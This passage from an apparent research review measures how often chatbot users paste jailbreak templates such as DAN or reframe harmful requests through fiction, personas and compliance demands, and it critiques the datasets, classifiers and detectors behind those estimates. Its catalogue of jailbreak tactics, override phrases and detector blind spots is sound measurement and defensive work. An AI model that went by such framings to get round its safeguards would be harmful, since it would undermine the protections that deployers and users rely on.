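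The correction is rough. Three of the sixteen patterns are too broad, and they account for 907 of the matches, about 14%. One of them matches any mention of "developer mode", which somebody might type when asking about a phone. The language model that judged the matches was given only the first 600 characters of each message, and in 23% of the jailbreak items the matching phrase came later than that. Where the phrase was visible, the model accepted 87.7% of matches, compared with 82.4% overall. Using the higher figure would raise the share by less than one percentage point. The model was also instructed to reject pasted material, so it may have rejected a few real templates because they were pasted.

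Searching for override phrases can also miscount pasted templates. It counts users who type "forget your rules" without copying anything, and it misses templates that set up an unrestricted character in other words. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, but we can't tell from Zeng and colleagues' data which is larger.

### How many different texts?

The 6,403 matches contain 2,199 distinct texts, so 66% of the matches repeat an earlier message exactly. That is the highest repetition rate of any of Zeng and colleagues' categories. A single DAN template accounts for 191 matches. There are probably far fewer than 2,199 templates, because one template pasted with twenty different questions at the end counts as twenty distinct texts.

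Copying on this scale is good evidence that people pasted prompts rather than writing their own, but not of how many people did so. The LMSYS records don't identify users, so one person may have sent the same DAN text dozens of times, and a visitor comparing two models may have produced two records with one paste.

Repetition alone isn't evidence of a jailbreak. In the English part of the log, more than a third of all opening messages duplicate another one. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of LMSYS prompts built on the same wording and suspected that scripts had submitted them in batches. The problem is larger in the newer WildChat data because of the automated prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson found dated after September 2024. A search for repeated text in those months would turn up mostly automated jobs, so anyone extending the template count past 2024 would have to search for the jailbreak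 wording itself.

### Templates tend to come in the first message

Zeng and colleagues also tracked where in a conversation each kind of language appears. They put override phrases in a "coercive" group, together with demanding speech and false claims of authority. This group appears in 1.14% of opening messages and 0.53% of second messages, then rises to 0.74% by the twelfth. Insults, threats and swearing rise from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% by the twelfth.

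Zeng and colleagues attribute this to people arriving with an override already prepared, while anger builds up during the chat. That makes sense, since a template is meant to set the rules for everything that follows. However, the figures cover the whole group, about half of which is demanding speech. Some demands, such as telling the chatbot to stop apologising, only make sense after it has answered, which suggests that override phrases make up much of the opening peak. But people could easily open a conversation with one of the yes-or-no classification tasks that the patterns mistook for demands.

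If templates do come first, a study of opening messages alone will find them more often than a study of whole conversations. The main hand-labelled dataset covers only opening messages.

### A quarter of the toxic messages in ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues labelled 7.10% of the opening messages in ToxicChat as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaking. Jailbreaks therefore make up about 25% of the toxic messages (1.75 / 7.10), a much larger share than in either of the large logs.

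The 25% is an upper limit for templates, because the jailbreaking label covers any deliberate trick, including those users made up themselves. Some of the examples Lin and colleagues print are only a sentence or two long. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it's a famous novelist who can swear as much as it likes. In another, the user invents an unrestricted chatbot with a silly name. These could have come from a forum, but the users could just as easily have made them up on the spot, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in real use are reusable, reasoning that a trick made for a single request takes more effort and can't be shared, but they give no count to support this.

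The division is also correct only if every jailbreaking message is labelled toxic. Lin and colleagues describe jailbreaking as "a special case of toxic inputs", so most of these messages presumably have both labels. Even if none did, jailbreaks would make up 1.75 / 8.85 ≈ 20% of the toxic and jailbreaking messages combined. With about 180 jailbreaking messages among 720 toxic ones, sampling error alone could move the 25% by about three points in either direction.

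### Why the estimates differ

| Source of the messages | Jailbreaks counted | Divided by | Share | For templates, this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–24 | seven templates | user turns that either classifier flagged | 3.6% | a floor |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | seven templates | user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged | 6.2% | a floor |
| WildChat sample, 2023 | reusable jailbreaks, found by hand | messages that drew a flagged answer from Mistral | 4.5% | neither |
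| LMSYS-Chat-1M in English, 2023 | override phrases, corrected | turns that either detector marked | 7.1% | neither |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M in English, 2023 | override phrases, corrected | turns with a moderation flag | 9.6% | neither |
| ToxicChat, March–April 2023 | every kind of trick | opening messages that people labelled toxic | 25% | a ceiling |

ToxicChat is the outlier, and its use of opening messages can't fully explain why. The English part of the LMSYS log has 775,572 opening messages. Even if all 6,403 override phrases were in those messages, only 0.83% of the messages would contain one, less than half of ToxicChat's 1.75%. Dividing by the number of toxic messages can't explain the gap either. Human readers judged 7.10% of ToxicChat's messages toxic, while the classifier flagged 4.03% of LMSYS openings, so ToxicChat's larger divisor lowers its share.

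So either ToxicChat contains more jailbreaks or its readers recognised more of them. Both are plausible. People can spot a trick that uses none of the sixteen patterns, including one the user has just invented. The messages also come from two weeks in spring 2023, soon after the Vicuna demo opened, when many visitors may have been trying out jailbreaks they had read about. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

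These lower bounds apply only to flagged messages. The classifiers missed many harmful requests, especially polite ones, and counting the missed requests that had no template would lower the share. Templates could therefore make up less than 3.6% of all harmful requests in WildChat.

The counts agree better as shares of all user messages, harmful or not. The seven templates account for 0.37% of user turns in WildChat, the hand check found jailbreaks in 0.27% of its sample, and override phrases appear in 0.35% to 0.43% of English turns in the LMSYS log. These rates equal roughly one message in every 230 to 370. Only the hand check's figure depends on a toxicity classifier, which was used to choose the messages to read.

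### Larger "jailbreak" counts that measure something else

Zheng and colleagues published a table of jailbreak "attempts" in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but it doesn't show how often users paste a ready-made jailbreak, because it counts any conversation with a flagged user message as an attempt.

| Model | Conversations | "Attempts" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
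| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |

The table counts almost a quarter of Vicuna-33B conversations as jailbreak attempts, but in many of these people were very likely writing erotica. Of the 6,721 Vicuna-33B conversations that Zheng and colleagues list as "successes", 6,279 have a sexual flag. The counts also include duplicates, so a few persistent users could have produced many of the conversations counted.

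The override phrases give a rough check. The seven models in the table have a total of 27,503 attempts, and Zeng and colleagues' patterns matched 6,403 messages across all 25 models in the English part of the log. Even if every match came from a different one of these attempts, more than three-quarters of the attempts would have no match. Some of the unmatched attempts are in other languages, and some will contain a template that the patterns miss, but most must be requests with no stock jailbreak phrase.

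Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, apply a similar rule to a larger collection, which combines LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat with four smaller datasets, two of them from events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side scores above 0.5 for toxicity, and as a successful one if the chatbot's side does too. By this rule, 110,229 of the 2,224,629 conversations (5.0%) are jailbreaks. They say they ignored intent because it's hard to measure in real conversations, which is a fair reason, but it means they counted toxic conversations rather than jailbreaks.

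The choice of definition affects the paper's main finding that jailbreaks are no more complex than normal conversations. The paper compares about 104,000 conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses. Nearly all the differences were negligible, although successful jailbreaks were slightly longer. The paper concludes from this that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that attackers and defenders are not in an escalating arms race.

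The comparison, at least in the two big logs, was mostly between erotica and insults and everything else. If templates make up less than a tenth of the toxic messages, they could typically be many times longer and more elaborate than ordinary messages without changing the average much. The finding fits well with the idea that most harmful requests are simply worded, but it's weak evidence about how complex the actual jailbreaks are or whether they were getting more complex over time.

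## Where do ready-made jailbreaks come from, and how do they change?

Most ready-made jailbreaks come from forums and websites where people share prompts. A member of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT came up with the best-known template, Do Anything Now (DAN), in December 2022, according to *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, an article in the internet-culture newsletter Garbage Day. The forum then became something like a group project to get ChatGPT to break its rules.

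Sites for sharing jailbreaks soon followed. Fortune (2023) reported that April that visitors to JailbreakChat could add their own templates, try other people's, and vote on how well they worked.

Researchers can collect templates from these places without searching chat logs. This gives them far more texts, often with a date and an account name, but it doesn't show how often people used each template.

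### JailbreakHub

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks. Their collection, JailbreakHub, draws on fourteen sources:

| Platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | three forums | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord, a chat platform | six servers | 1,106 | 469 |
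| Prompt-sharing websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | two | 216 | 2 |

The researchers chose the Reddit forums with the most posts mentioning ChatGPT. To find Discord servers, they searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked through the twenty largest results, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts.

A prompt generally counted as a jailbreak if the platform's users had labelled it as one. On r/ChatGPT, FlowGPT and Discord, the label was a tag such as "jailbreak" or "bypass". On AIPRM, the word "jailbreak" had to appear in the title, description or text. Everything on JailbreakChat and the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a candidate. For Reddit and Discord, the researchers then used software to extract prompts posted in a standard format and reviewed the results by hand. This method must have missed jailbreaks posted without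 a tag or in the middle of a discussion. The 163,549 posts from r/ChatGPT produced only 176 prompts.

As a check, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the ordinary prompts. Their agreement was almost perfect (0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers), which shows that they understood "jailbreak" in the same way. But the count of 1,405 depends on the tags, and this score doesn't measure how often the three people agreed with them.

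### The complaint about the labels

Piet and colleagues tried to use JailbreakHub to test jailbreak detectors and found its labels too inaccurate. They started with 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, more than twice the number Shen and colleagues report, and don't explain the difference. Removing duplicates left 2,674 prompts, and they kept only 938 of those (35%) after relabelling.

Of the 1,736 discarded entries, 1,036 were long role-play scenarios from FlowGPT, written to get explicit content out of a chatbot. The rest included other single-purpose jailbreaks, harmful requests without a jailbreak, borderline or harmless prompts, and instructions for using a template.

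Some of this is a disagreement about definitions. Piet and colleagues wanted only jailbreaks that work with any request, so they rejected an erotic scenario even if its author had written it to get past a refusal. The FlowGPT users who tagged it "jailbreak" weren't obviously wrong. But labeling a harmless prompt or a set of instructions as a jailbreak is an error. Piet and colleagues also acknowledge that Shen and colleagues didn't design the collection for training detectors.

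The 35% suggests that JailbreakHub contains many fewer reusable templates than its headline count, though it can't be applied directly to the 1,405 prompts because Piet and colleagues began with a different number. Later studies still use the original labels. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, lists the collection as 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts.

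### Who shared them, and how long they were

The jailbreaks in JailbreakHub came from at least 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the people sharing them were amateurs. But 28 accounts (3.5%) kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine each, for a total of about 250, or 18% of all the jailbreaks. The most active account, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days.

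The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts on the same platforms. Those ordinary prompts are also long, since people seldom publish one-line questions. The average user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M has only 70 tokens, so a pasted jailbreak template would stand out there.

Jailbreaks also grew longer during 2023. Their average length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues link the peaks to the releases, which is plausible but based on only three peaks. Creo and colleagues found that WildChat users' messages did not grow more complex over time. The two findings are compatible because jailbreak templates make up so little of WildChat.

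### Families of similar texts

People rarely write a template from scratch. To find related texts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find groups with many links. This produced 131 groups of texts, which the paper calls "communities".

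About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine texts. On average, these small groups appeared on two sources, came from two accounts, and lasted 42 days from first post to last. The larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts, and 208 days. Shen and colleagues think that effective templates spread and attract new versions while the others disappear. That may be right, but a group with more texts tends to span more days and sources whether or not its texts work.

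The original DAN family ran from January to October 2023. A second family, which combined several techniques, appeared a month after DAN did, and its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for DAN. Other families had the chatbot give two contrasting answers or placed everything inside a fictional world.

The start dates are approximate. For example, the original DAN prompt appeared on r/ChatGPT weeks before the earliest DAN text in the collection, which dates from 8 January 2023 and comes from a different Reddit forum.

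### Old templates stop working

One reason for templates to change is that chatbots learn to refuse them. Shen and colleagues took five templates from each of the eleven largest families and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules of the time disallowed. They put the results to three versions of GPT-3.5, and also asked the questions with no template:

| GPT-3.5 version | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with a template |
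|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% |

The model answered a large share of the plain questions because many were about topics it usually helped with, such as political lobbying and legal advice. By November, adding a template made an answer much less likely, so anyone who had copied a popular one in the spring would have needed a new one. The model even refused simple arithmetic when it came with one of the templates that had stopped working, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against them.

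### From forums to websites

Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's new jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Families of templates usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family that appeared on Discord took 109 days to reach a website and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection.

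The move to websites was mostly a move to FlowGPT. The prompts from AIPRM end in June 2023, and JailbreakChat stopped updating after May, so FlowGPT was the only one of the three sites still contributing. All 1,036 role-play scenarios that Piet and colleagues excluded in that first step also came from FlowGPT, and two of the newest large families appeared only there. So part of the apparent migration may be FlowGPT users tagging erotic role-play as "jailbreak", rather than people moving reusable templates from Discord. Shen and colleagues' monthly shares don't distinguish between the two.

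### How fast does the wording drift?

A jailbreak detector trained on one month's templates may miss those from a later month. Piet and colleagues built a dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, to measure this. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign WildChat messages from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are relabelled prompts from JailbreakHub, and the other 3,000 come from a simulation based on votes.

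For the simulation, Piet and colleagues took 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, which held 76 usable templates, and calculated each template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day. They then drew ten templates a day at random. For each draw, they chose with equal probability between two imaginary users, one who favours templates with the most net votes and one who favours those gaining votes fastest.

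Suppose the site lists only two templates. A has 300 net votes and is gaining 2 a day, while B has 100 and is gaining 8. The first user picks A with probability 300/400, or 75%, and the second with probability 2/10, or 20%. A's overall chance is the average, 47.5%, so B is slightly more likely to be picked even though it has only a quarter of the votes.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of the dataset and ran it on the rest. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. That increase is large for a service that has to catch nearly everything, since misses would rise from 20 to 550 per 10,000 jailbreaks. But the detector still caught more than 94% at that point, so most of the jailbreaks must have resembled those of the first month.

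The drift was slow enough that the detector could be updated using its own predictions. When Piet and colleagues retrained it this way every week, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period while wrongly flagging one benign prompt in a thousand. Retraining on correct labels did no better. Retraining on predictions works only if new templates look like old ones. Two automated methods produce jailbreaks that look quite different, and of those that had drawn a harmful answer, the detector caught just 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

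The figures probably understate how fast new wording appears. With 3,000 draws from 76 templates, each template comes up about forty times on average, so the later months contain many texts that were already in the detector's training data. If JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, the later changes in that part of the data come from votes moving between existing templates.

A few templates could also account for much of the rise in misses. If the jailbreaks in the dataset were spread evenly over time, any four weeks would contain about 360, and 5.5% of that is about twenty misses. One popular template that the detector failed to recognise could produce most of those.

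### Templates offered and templates used

The benign half of JailbreaksOverTime consists of real user interactions. Piet and colleagues describe the whole dataset this way, but the jailbreaks are mostly forum posts and simulated draws, and the researchers attached harmful questions from other datasets to nearly all of them. Only the 54 jailbreaks they found in WildChat are known to come from actual conversations.

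Forum posts show which jailbreaks people share, but not how often others use them, because each post counts once however many people copy it. Votes don't measure use directly either. Many people presumably copied a template without logging in to vote. JailbreakChat also listed the templates with the most votes first, which would have helped those templates collect more.

Votes also don't measure repeated use. In WildChat, more than twice as many users pasted DAN as pasted the erotic template Narotica, but Narotica appeared far more often.

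Template rankings do seem to differ between JailbreakChat and WildChat. On 9 June 2023, the top template on JailbreakChat was Dev Mode v2, which isn't among the seven most prominent templates that Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat. The comparison is loose, since WildChat covers a full year and users may rename templates. A better test would rank the 76 JailbreakChat templates by votes and by uses in WildChat over the same months. Piet and colleagues had both datasets but used WildChat only for its benign messages.

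The size of a collection is an even weaker guide to how much people use the prompts in it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on prompt security, pools 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 datasets released with research papers. Some of these datasets contain prompts produced by particular attack methods, so many of the prompts may never have been posted on a forum.

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), which asked users directly, 168 men and 60 women reported jailbreaking a chatbot. They did so to explore its limits, to entertain themselves, or to get information it had refused to give, in about equal numbers. Their answers are evidence that people jailbreak chatbots, but "jailbreaking" here could mean pasting a template or inventing their own trick.

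### Do templates still circulate?

The audience for ready-made jailbreaks has grown. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues described it, and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). Members were already moving to Discord, where much of the sharing had taken place in early 2023.

Other forums remain open. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) studied a set of templates for Anthropic's Claude models that one person distributes through Reddit, GitHub and a personal website. Their creator offers several versions and uses a different approach for the newest model, so templates still change as models do. The Reddit forum where people discuss them has 37,000 weekly visitors but only 148 weekly contributions, so a study of the posts alone would miss nearly all of its visitors.

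Criminals are also interested in jailbreaks. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken models. But Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) think the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack is overstated. Their paper, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, draws on a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It also reports encouraging signs that chatbots' safeguards are limiting harmful use.

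Some people avoid templates by using a model that doesn't refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for such "uncensored" models and found 32 listings that mentioned 61 of them. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported on a subscription service that its seller marketed as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Its customers can presumably ask for what they want in plain words, and their requests won't appear in the logs of mainstream chatbots.

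## How do users disguise or reframe requests in their own words?

Users who don't paste a template often put their own framing around a harmful request, most commonly fiction. It is much harder to tell how often the fiction is a disguise, because the largest study of users' wording counts almost any detail around a harmful request as a way to get past a refusal, including details of stories that users may simply have wanted to read.

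In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat for what they call jailbreak tactics. A tactic is a single device in a message, such as an invented setting or a claim to be doing research, so one message can contain several. They wanted material for new test prompts, but their search also produced a detailed catalogue of how people in the two logs word harmful requests.

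### How the researchers found the tactics

Jiang and colleagues started with conversations with only one user message and one reply, and kept those in which OpenAI's classifier flagged either the message or the reply. They counted flags on replies because the classifier sometimes misses a subtle request.

The next step was meant to remove plain requests. The researchers sent each message to Tulu2-7B, an open model with light safety training, and used the classifier Llama Guard to check whether its answers were harmful. They kept only the messages that drew a harmful answer, presumably because they expected even this model to refuse a blunt request. This left 16,854 messages, including 7,873 from LMSYS, a number equal to about 14% of the flagged conversations in that log.

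The researchers then read about 200 of the messages and defined 35 tactics. For the rest, GPT-4 first condensed each message to a simple harmful request. It then compared the message with the condensed version and listed every tactic it found, quoting the relevant passage and defining any tactic that wasn't among the 35. Finally, software grouped definitions with similar meanings, so a "fantasy context" and a "make-believe scenario" counted as one tactic.

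Jiang and colleagues also counted the tactics in other collections for comparison, including 666 templates from Shen and colleagues and three datasets for training models to be safe:

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Tactics in all | Distinct clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 105,438 | 5,688 |
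| Shared jailbreak templates | 666 | 6.57 | 4,378 | 510 |
| HH-RLHF (safety training) | 500 | 1.77 | 884 | 66 |
| Safety Llamas (safety training) | 500 | 1.82 | 911 | 66 |
| Safe-RLHF (safety training) | 500 | 2.07 | 1,034 | 84 |

The paper concludes that real users' messages contain a greater variety of tactics than the shared templates do. But the logs supplied 25 times as many messages, and a larger sample will nearly always contain more distinct tactics. The templates have more distinct clusters per prompt (0.77 versus 0.34), but that measure favors the smaller sample because new tactics become rarer as a sample grows.

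### The commonest tactics

The paper gives shares for the fifteen commonest tactics. Here they are in four rough groups:

| What the user does | Tactics | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a setting or character | fictitious scenario 15.5%, a personality for the model 8.8%, objectifying a character 4.1% | 28.4% |
| Tells the model to comply | enforced compliance 8.2%, a leading sentence for the reply 8.0%, enforced rule-breaking 3.7%, ignoring earlier instructions 1.7% | 21.6% |
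| Adds side details or a format | irrelevant details 7.0%, style rules 2.6%, a request nested in another task 2.5%, irrelevant instructions 2.5%, an output template 2.4%, another form such as a script 1.7% | 18.7% |
| Softens or encodes the wording | code words 4.3%, milder expressions 4.2% | 8.5% |

Users copied some of this wording. The paper's example of enforced compliance is a line from DAN, one of the templates that people pasted into WildChat, and the shares count copied and original text together.

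The paper doesn't say whether its percentages are shares of all tactics or shares of messages. If 15.5% is a share of tactics, GPT-4 labelled a fictitious scenario about 16,300 times, or almost once per message. If it's a share of messages, only about 2,600 messages had one. The first reading is more likely. With more than six tactics per message, shares of messages should add up to over 600%, but these fifteen add up to 77%. Even on the first reading, fewer messages may have used fiction than the rate suggests, because GPT-4 could find several fictional devices in one message.

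Fiction looks less dominant in an appendix that counts narrower clusters. The largest, at 5.9%, is "specific detailed instructions", which is hardly a trick, since people also give chatbots detailed instructions for harmless tasks. "Fictional justifications" account for 5.3%, and disguising a harmful act as a scientific study accounts for only 0.8%.

Some users claim a profession or give a good reason for their request. One user in the logs asked for jokes about psychological disorders and claimed to be a comedy writer for a talk show. GPT-4 labelled this a "false professional pretext". The user may have been lying, but the claim is plausible because talk shows employ comedy writers.

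Jiang and colleagues also found tactics that they say earlier research had not documented systematically, such as putting a content warning before the harmful part, blaming the model in advance for not complying, and presenting the harm as humour. A content warning is another ambiguous case, because people who write explicit fiction often include one for their readers.

### Why the tactic count is probably too high

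The filter selects messages by how Tulu2 answered, not by how the user worded them. An undisguised request therefore passes if the model answers it, as a lightly trained model often will. Piet and colleagues had the same problem when they used Mistral's answers to look for jailbreaks in WildChat. The filter can also discard a disguised request because Tulu2 refused it.

If a plain request passes the filter, GPT-4 is unlikely to identify it as plain, because its instructions describe every message as a "jailbreaking version" of a simple request, revised to be harder to detect. The instructions tell GPT-4 to identify all the tactics without inventing irrelevant ones, but don't mention that there may be none.

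Several of the 35 tactics also describe ordinary writing. One is asking politely, and the paper's example is a request for a short erotic story that begins "will you please". The example of "irrelevant distractor instructions" is a request for a very long story with lots of dialogue, which is probably what the user wanted. One of the larger groups includes definitions such as explicitly telling the model, "without any subtlety", to produce harmful content, so a plain request counts as a tactic under that definition.

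GPT-4 can also split one idea into several tactics. Its instructions contain a worked example in which a user wants more threatening emails like one that a friend received, supposedly for research on hate speech. The example lists five tactics, but a person would probably count three of them as one disguise, because they all come from the research excuse, which makes the request sound noble, gives the model the role of a research assistant, and claims that the task meets ethical guidelines.

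The safety-training datasets give a rough idea of how many tactics could be false alarms. Jiang and colleagues describe the prompts in these datasets as not adversarial enough, yet GPT-4 still found 2,829 tactics in 1,500 of them, or about 1.9 each. If all of those were false alarms and the logs had the same number per message, about 4.4 of the 6.26 tactics per message would remain. But 1.9 may be too high an estimate of false alarms, because some of the prompts may really contain a trick. It could also be too low for long messages, which have more passages that GPT-4 could label. WildChat messages are much longer on average than LMSYS messages, and they also have more tactics each.

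Some of the 5,688 clusters describe much the same trick. "Fictional justifications", "creating a fictional scenario to bypass the AI's policy" and "creation of an alternate universe disregarding real world constraints" are separate clusters, though most readers would call them all fiction. A looser similarity threshold would have merged more clusters.

The catalogue is still useful for learning what kinds of framing people use, but it can't show what share of harmful requests are reframed, because everything in it passed a filter meant to remove requests without framing, and GPT-4 treated the rest as disguised.

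### A disguise, or the story the user wanted?

That assumption causes the most trouble when users ask for fiction. For example, one user asks for a sitcom scene in which the heroine emails everyone what she thinks of Dan. Condensing the message removes the sitcom and leaves a nasty email about Dan. The sitcom is then the difference between the two versions, so GPT-4 lists it as a tactic. A screenwriter would get the same labels as someone who wants to humiliate a colleague.

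Requests for fiction are common in WildChat. Gupta and colleagues had a language model read the first three exchanges of English conversations in the 2023–24 release and decide whether the user asked for fiction, defined broadly to include role-play and "what if" questions. On 300 conversations that the researchers also labelled by hand, 97% of the model's fiction labels were right, and it found 94% of the fiction. It was less reliable on explicit content, missing about a third of it.

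The model found fiction in 34% of the conversations. The table below compares these with the rest, using subtraction to get the second row:

| | Conversations | Flagged as toxic | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for fiction | 195,271 | 67,744 (35%) | 52,231 (27%) |
| Everything else | 378,182 | 27,126 (7%) | 5,493 (1.5%) |

About 71% of the toxic conversations and 90% of the explicit ones involve fiction, but not all of that fiction is a disguise. A user who asks for an erotic story and gets one has received what they asked for. Counting all the fiction as disguise would make it by far the most common disguise in the log, but would include these open requests.

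The stories also contain a lot that a disguise wouldn't need. Gupta and colleagues found that users write long, specific prompts and like familiar material such as romance, vampires, time travel and happy endings. Almost half the fiction conversations are fan fiction. One user spent days revising a story about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage. The log has more than thirty versions, in which the user changes the school, makes a scarf magical and gives the characters a child. This story is harmless, but people ask for erotica in much the same way. The researchers call the most persistent of these users "infinite story demanders" and think many enjoy reading endless variations.

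Gupta and colleagues report that 2% of fiction users, an estimated 200 people, account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduces fiction from 34% to 7.1% of the total. The finding that 71% of toxic conversations involve fiction may therefore depend heavily on the habits of a few hundred people, and a typical user's harmful request could look quite different.

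Deshmukh and colleagues studied how people revise their stories, using 275,635 English story prompts from the enlarged WildChat release. A language model classified 43.5% of them as explicit. The researchers grouped prompts that shared much of their text, then linked each one to the most similar earlier prompt in its group. This produced 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from one story and branching into its variations.

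About 40% of the 165,846 edits changed the plot, 15% changed only the wording, 14% changed a character's description, and 11% changed the model's role or instructions. Someone using a story just to disguise a request would have little reason to keep revising the plot. These figures cover both innocent and explicit stories, so they describe story writers in general. Only about 7% of the edits started from a prompt that contained a jailbreak, according to the researchers' automatic labels.

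Explicit stories went through more versions. Among users who wrote both kinds, trees with explicit content were 1.78 times as large as the others. Refusals explain at most part of this difference. The chatbots refused 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the rest, which may have made users keep trying, but Deshmukh and colleagues found that among trees without a refusal, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. These users seem to have kept going because they liked the stories.

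So fiction is probably the purpose of most of the sexual material. The argument is much weaker for content that a person could use outside the story. A user could send an insulting email from a sitcom script to the real Dan, and instructions for a crime still work when a character in a thriller reads them out. Those requests are a small part of what the classifiers flagged in 2023, and the published figures don't separate them from the rest of the fiction.

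Even when a user sincerely wants a story, that doesn't determine whether a chatbot should write it, and the company running the chatbot may still object to the request.

### What users do after a refusal

What a user does after a refusal can help show whether a story is a disguise. If a chatbot refuses the sitcom scene, a user who keeps the insults but changes the sitcom to a novel and then to a court transcript was probably using the story as a disguise, while one who keeps the sitcom and makes the email milder probably wanted the scene.

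Jiang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they used only conversations with a single exchange. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a visual tool for this in *JailbreakHunter*. They wanted to find private jailbreaks, which a search of public forums would miss. An analyst first filters a log for harmful replies and views groups of similar conversations on a map, alongside 666 published jailbreaks. The analyst can then open a conversation to see how it developed, and compare any message in it with the published jailbreaks by meaning and by shared words.

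Four specialists in language models and their safety told Jin and colleagues that jailbreaks that develop over several messages are difficult to analyse because they depend on the chatbot's earlier replies, so an analyst has to read the whole exchange. The specialists also saw no clear boundary between a jailbreak and a normal conversation. The tool leaves that judgement to the analyst, which seems wise. But the analyst starts from harmful replies, so the tool is poorly suited to finding people who reworded a request several times and never got an answer.

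Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measures how often users write again after a refusal. The study covers English conversations with fifteen models from the LMSYS and WildChat logs, and focuses on opening messages to which OpenAI's classifier gave more than a minimal risk score. In the thirteen combinations of model and log with enough data, the models refused 22,242 of these messages. The user wrote again in the same conversation in 3,046 cases, about one in seven.

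A language model sorted those second messages. Of the non-empty ones, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and 20% escalated with tactics such as personas, manipulation or threats. When the chatbot had answered instead of refusing, only 6.5% of second messages used such tactics, so escalation seems to be partly a reaction to refusal. But it followed fewer than 3% of the 22,242 refusals (20% of at most 3,046 messages).

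The 58% figure combines repeated and reworded prompts, so it doesn't show how often people reword or whether they change the story or the harmful part. With one GPT-3.5 version, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Deshmukh and colleagues counted unchanged repeats of sensitive story prompts separately, and found that users sent the same text again within two hours after 17% of refusals, compared with 8% of other replies.

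People who stopped writing after a refusal may have left because of it, or they may have been about to leave anyway. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses one message and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev separates the two explanations by comparing what users do next in each case. In seven of the thirteen combinations, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The comparison would be misleading if unmeasured differences in wording affected both whether the model refused and whether the user kept writing. Still, these refusals don't seem to have led users in general to look for better disguises.

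However, Deshmukh and colleagues found that 94.2% of revised story prompts were in a different conversation from the version they were based on, so many people evidently open a new chat and paste in the edited text. Some of the users who seem to have left after a refusal in Kireyev's data must therefore have tried again elsewhere, and some of the single-message conversations in Jiang and colleagues' sample could be later versions of an earlier request.

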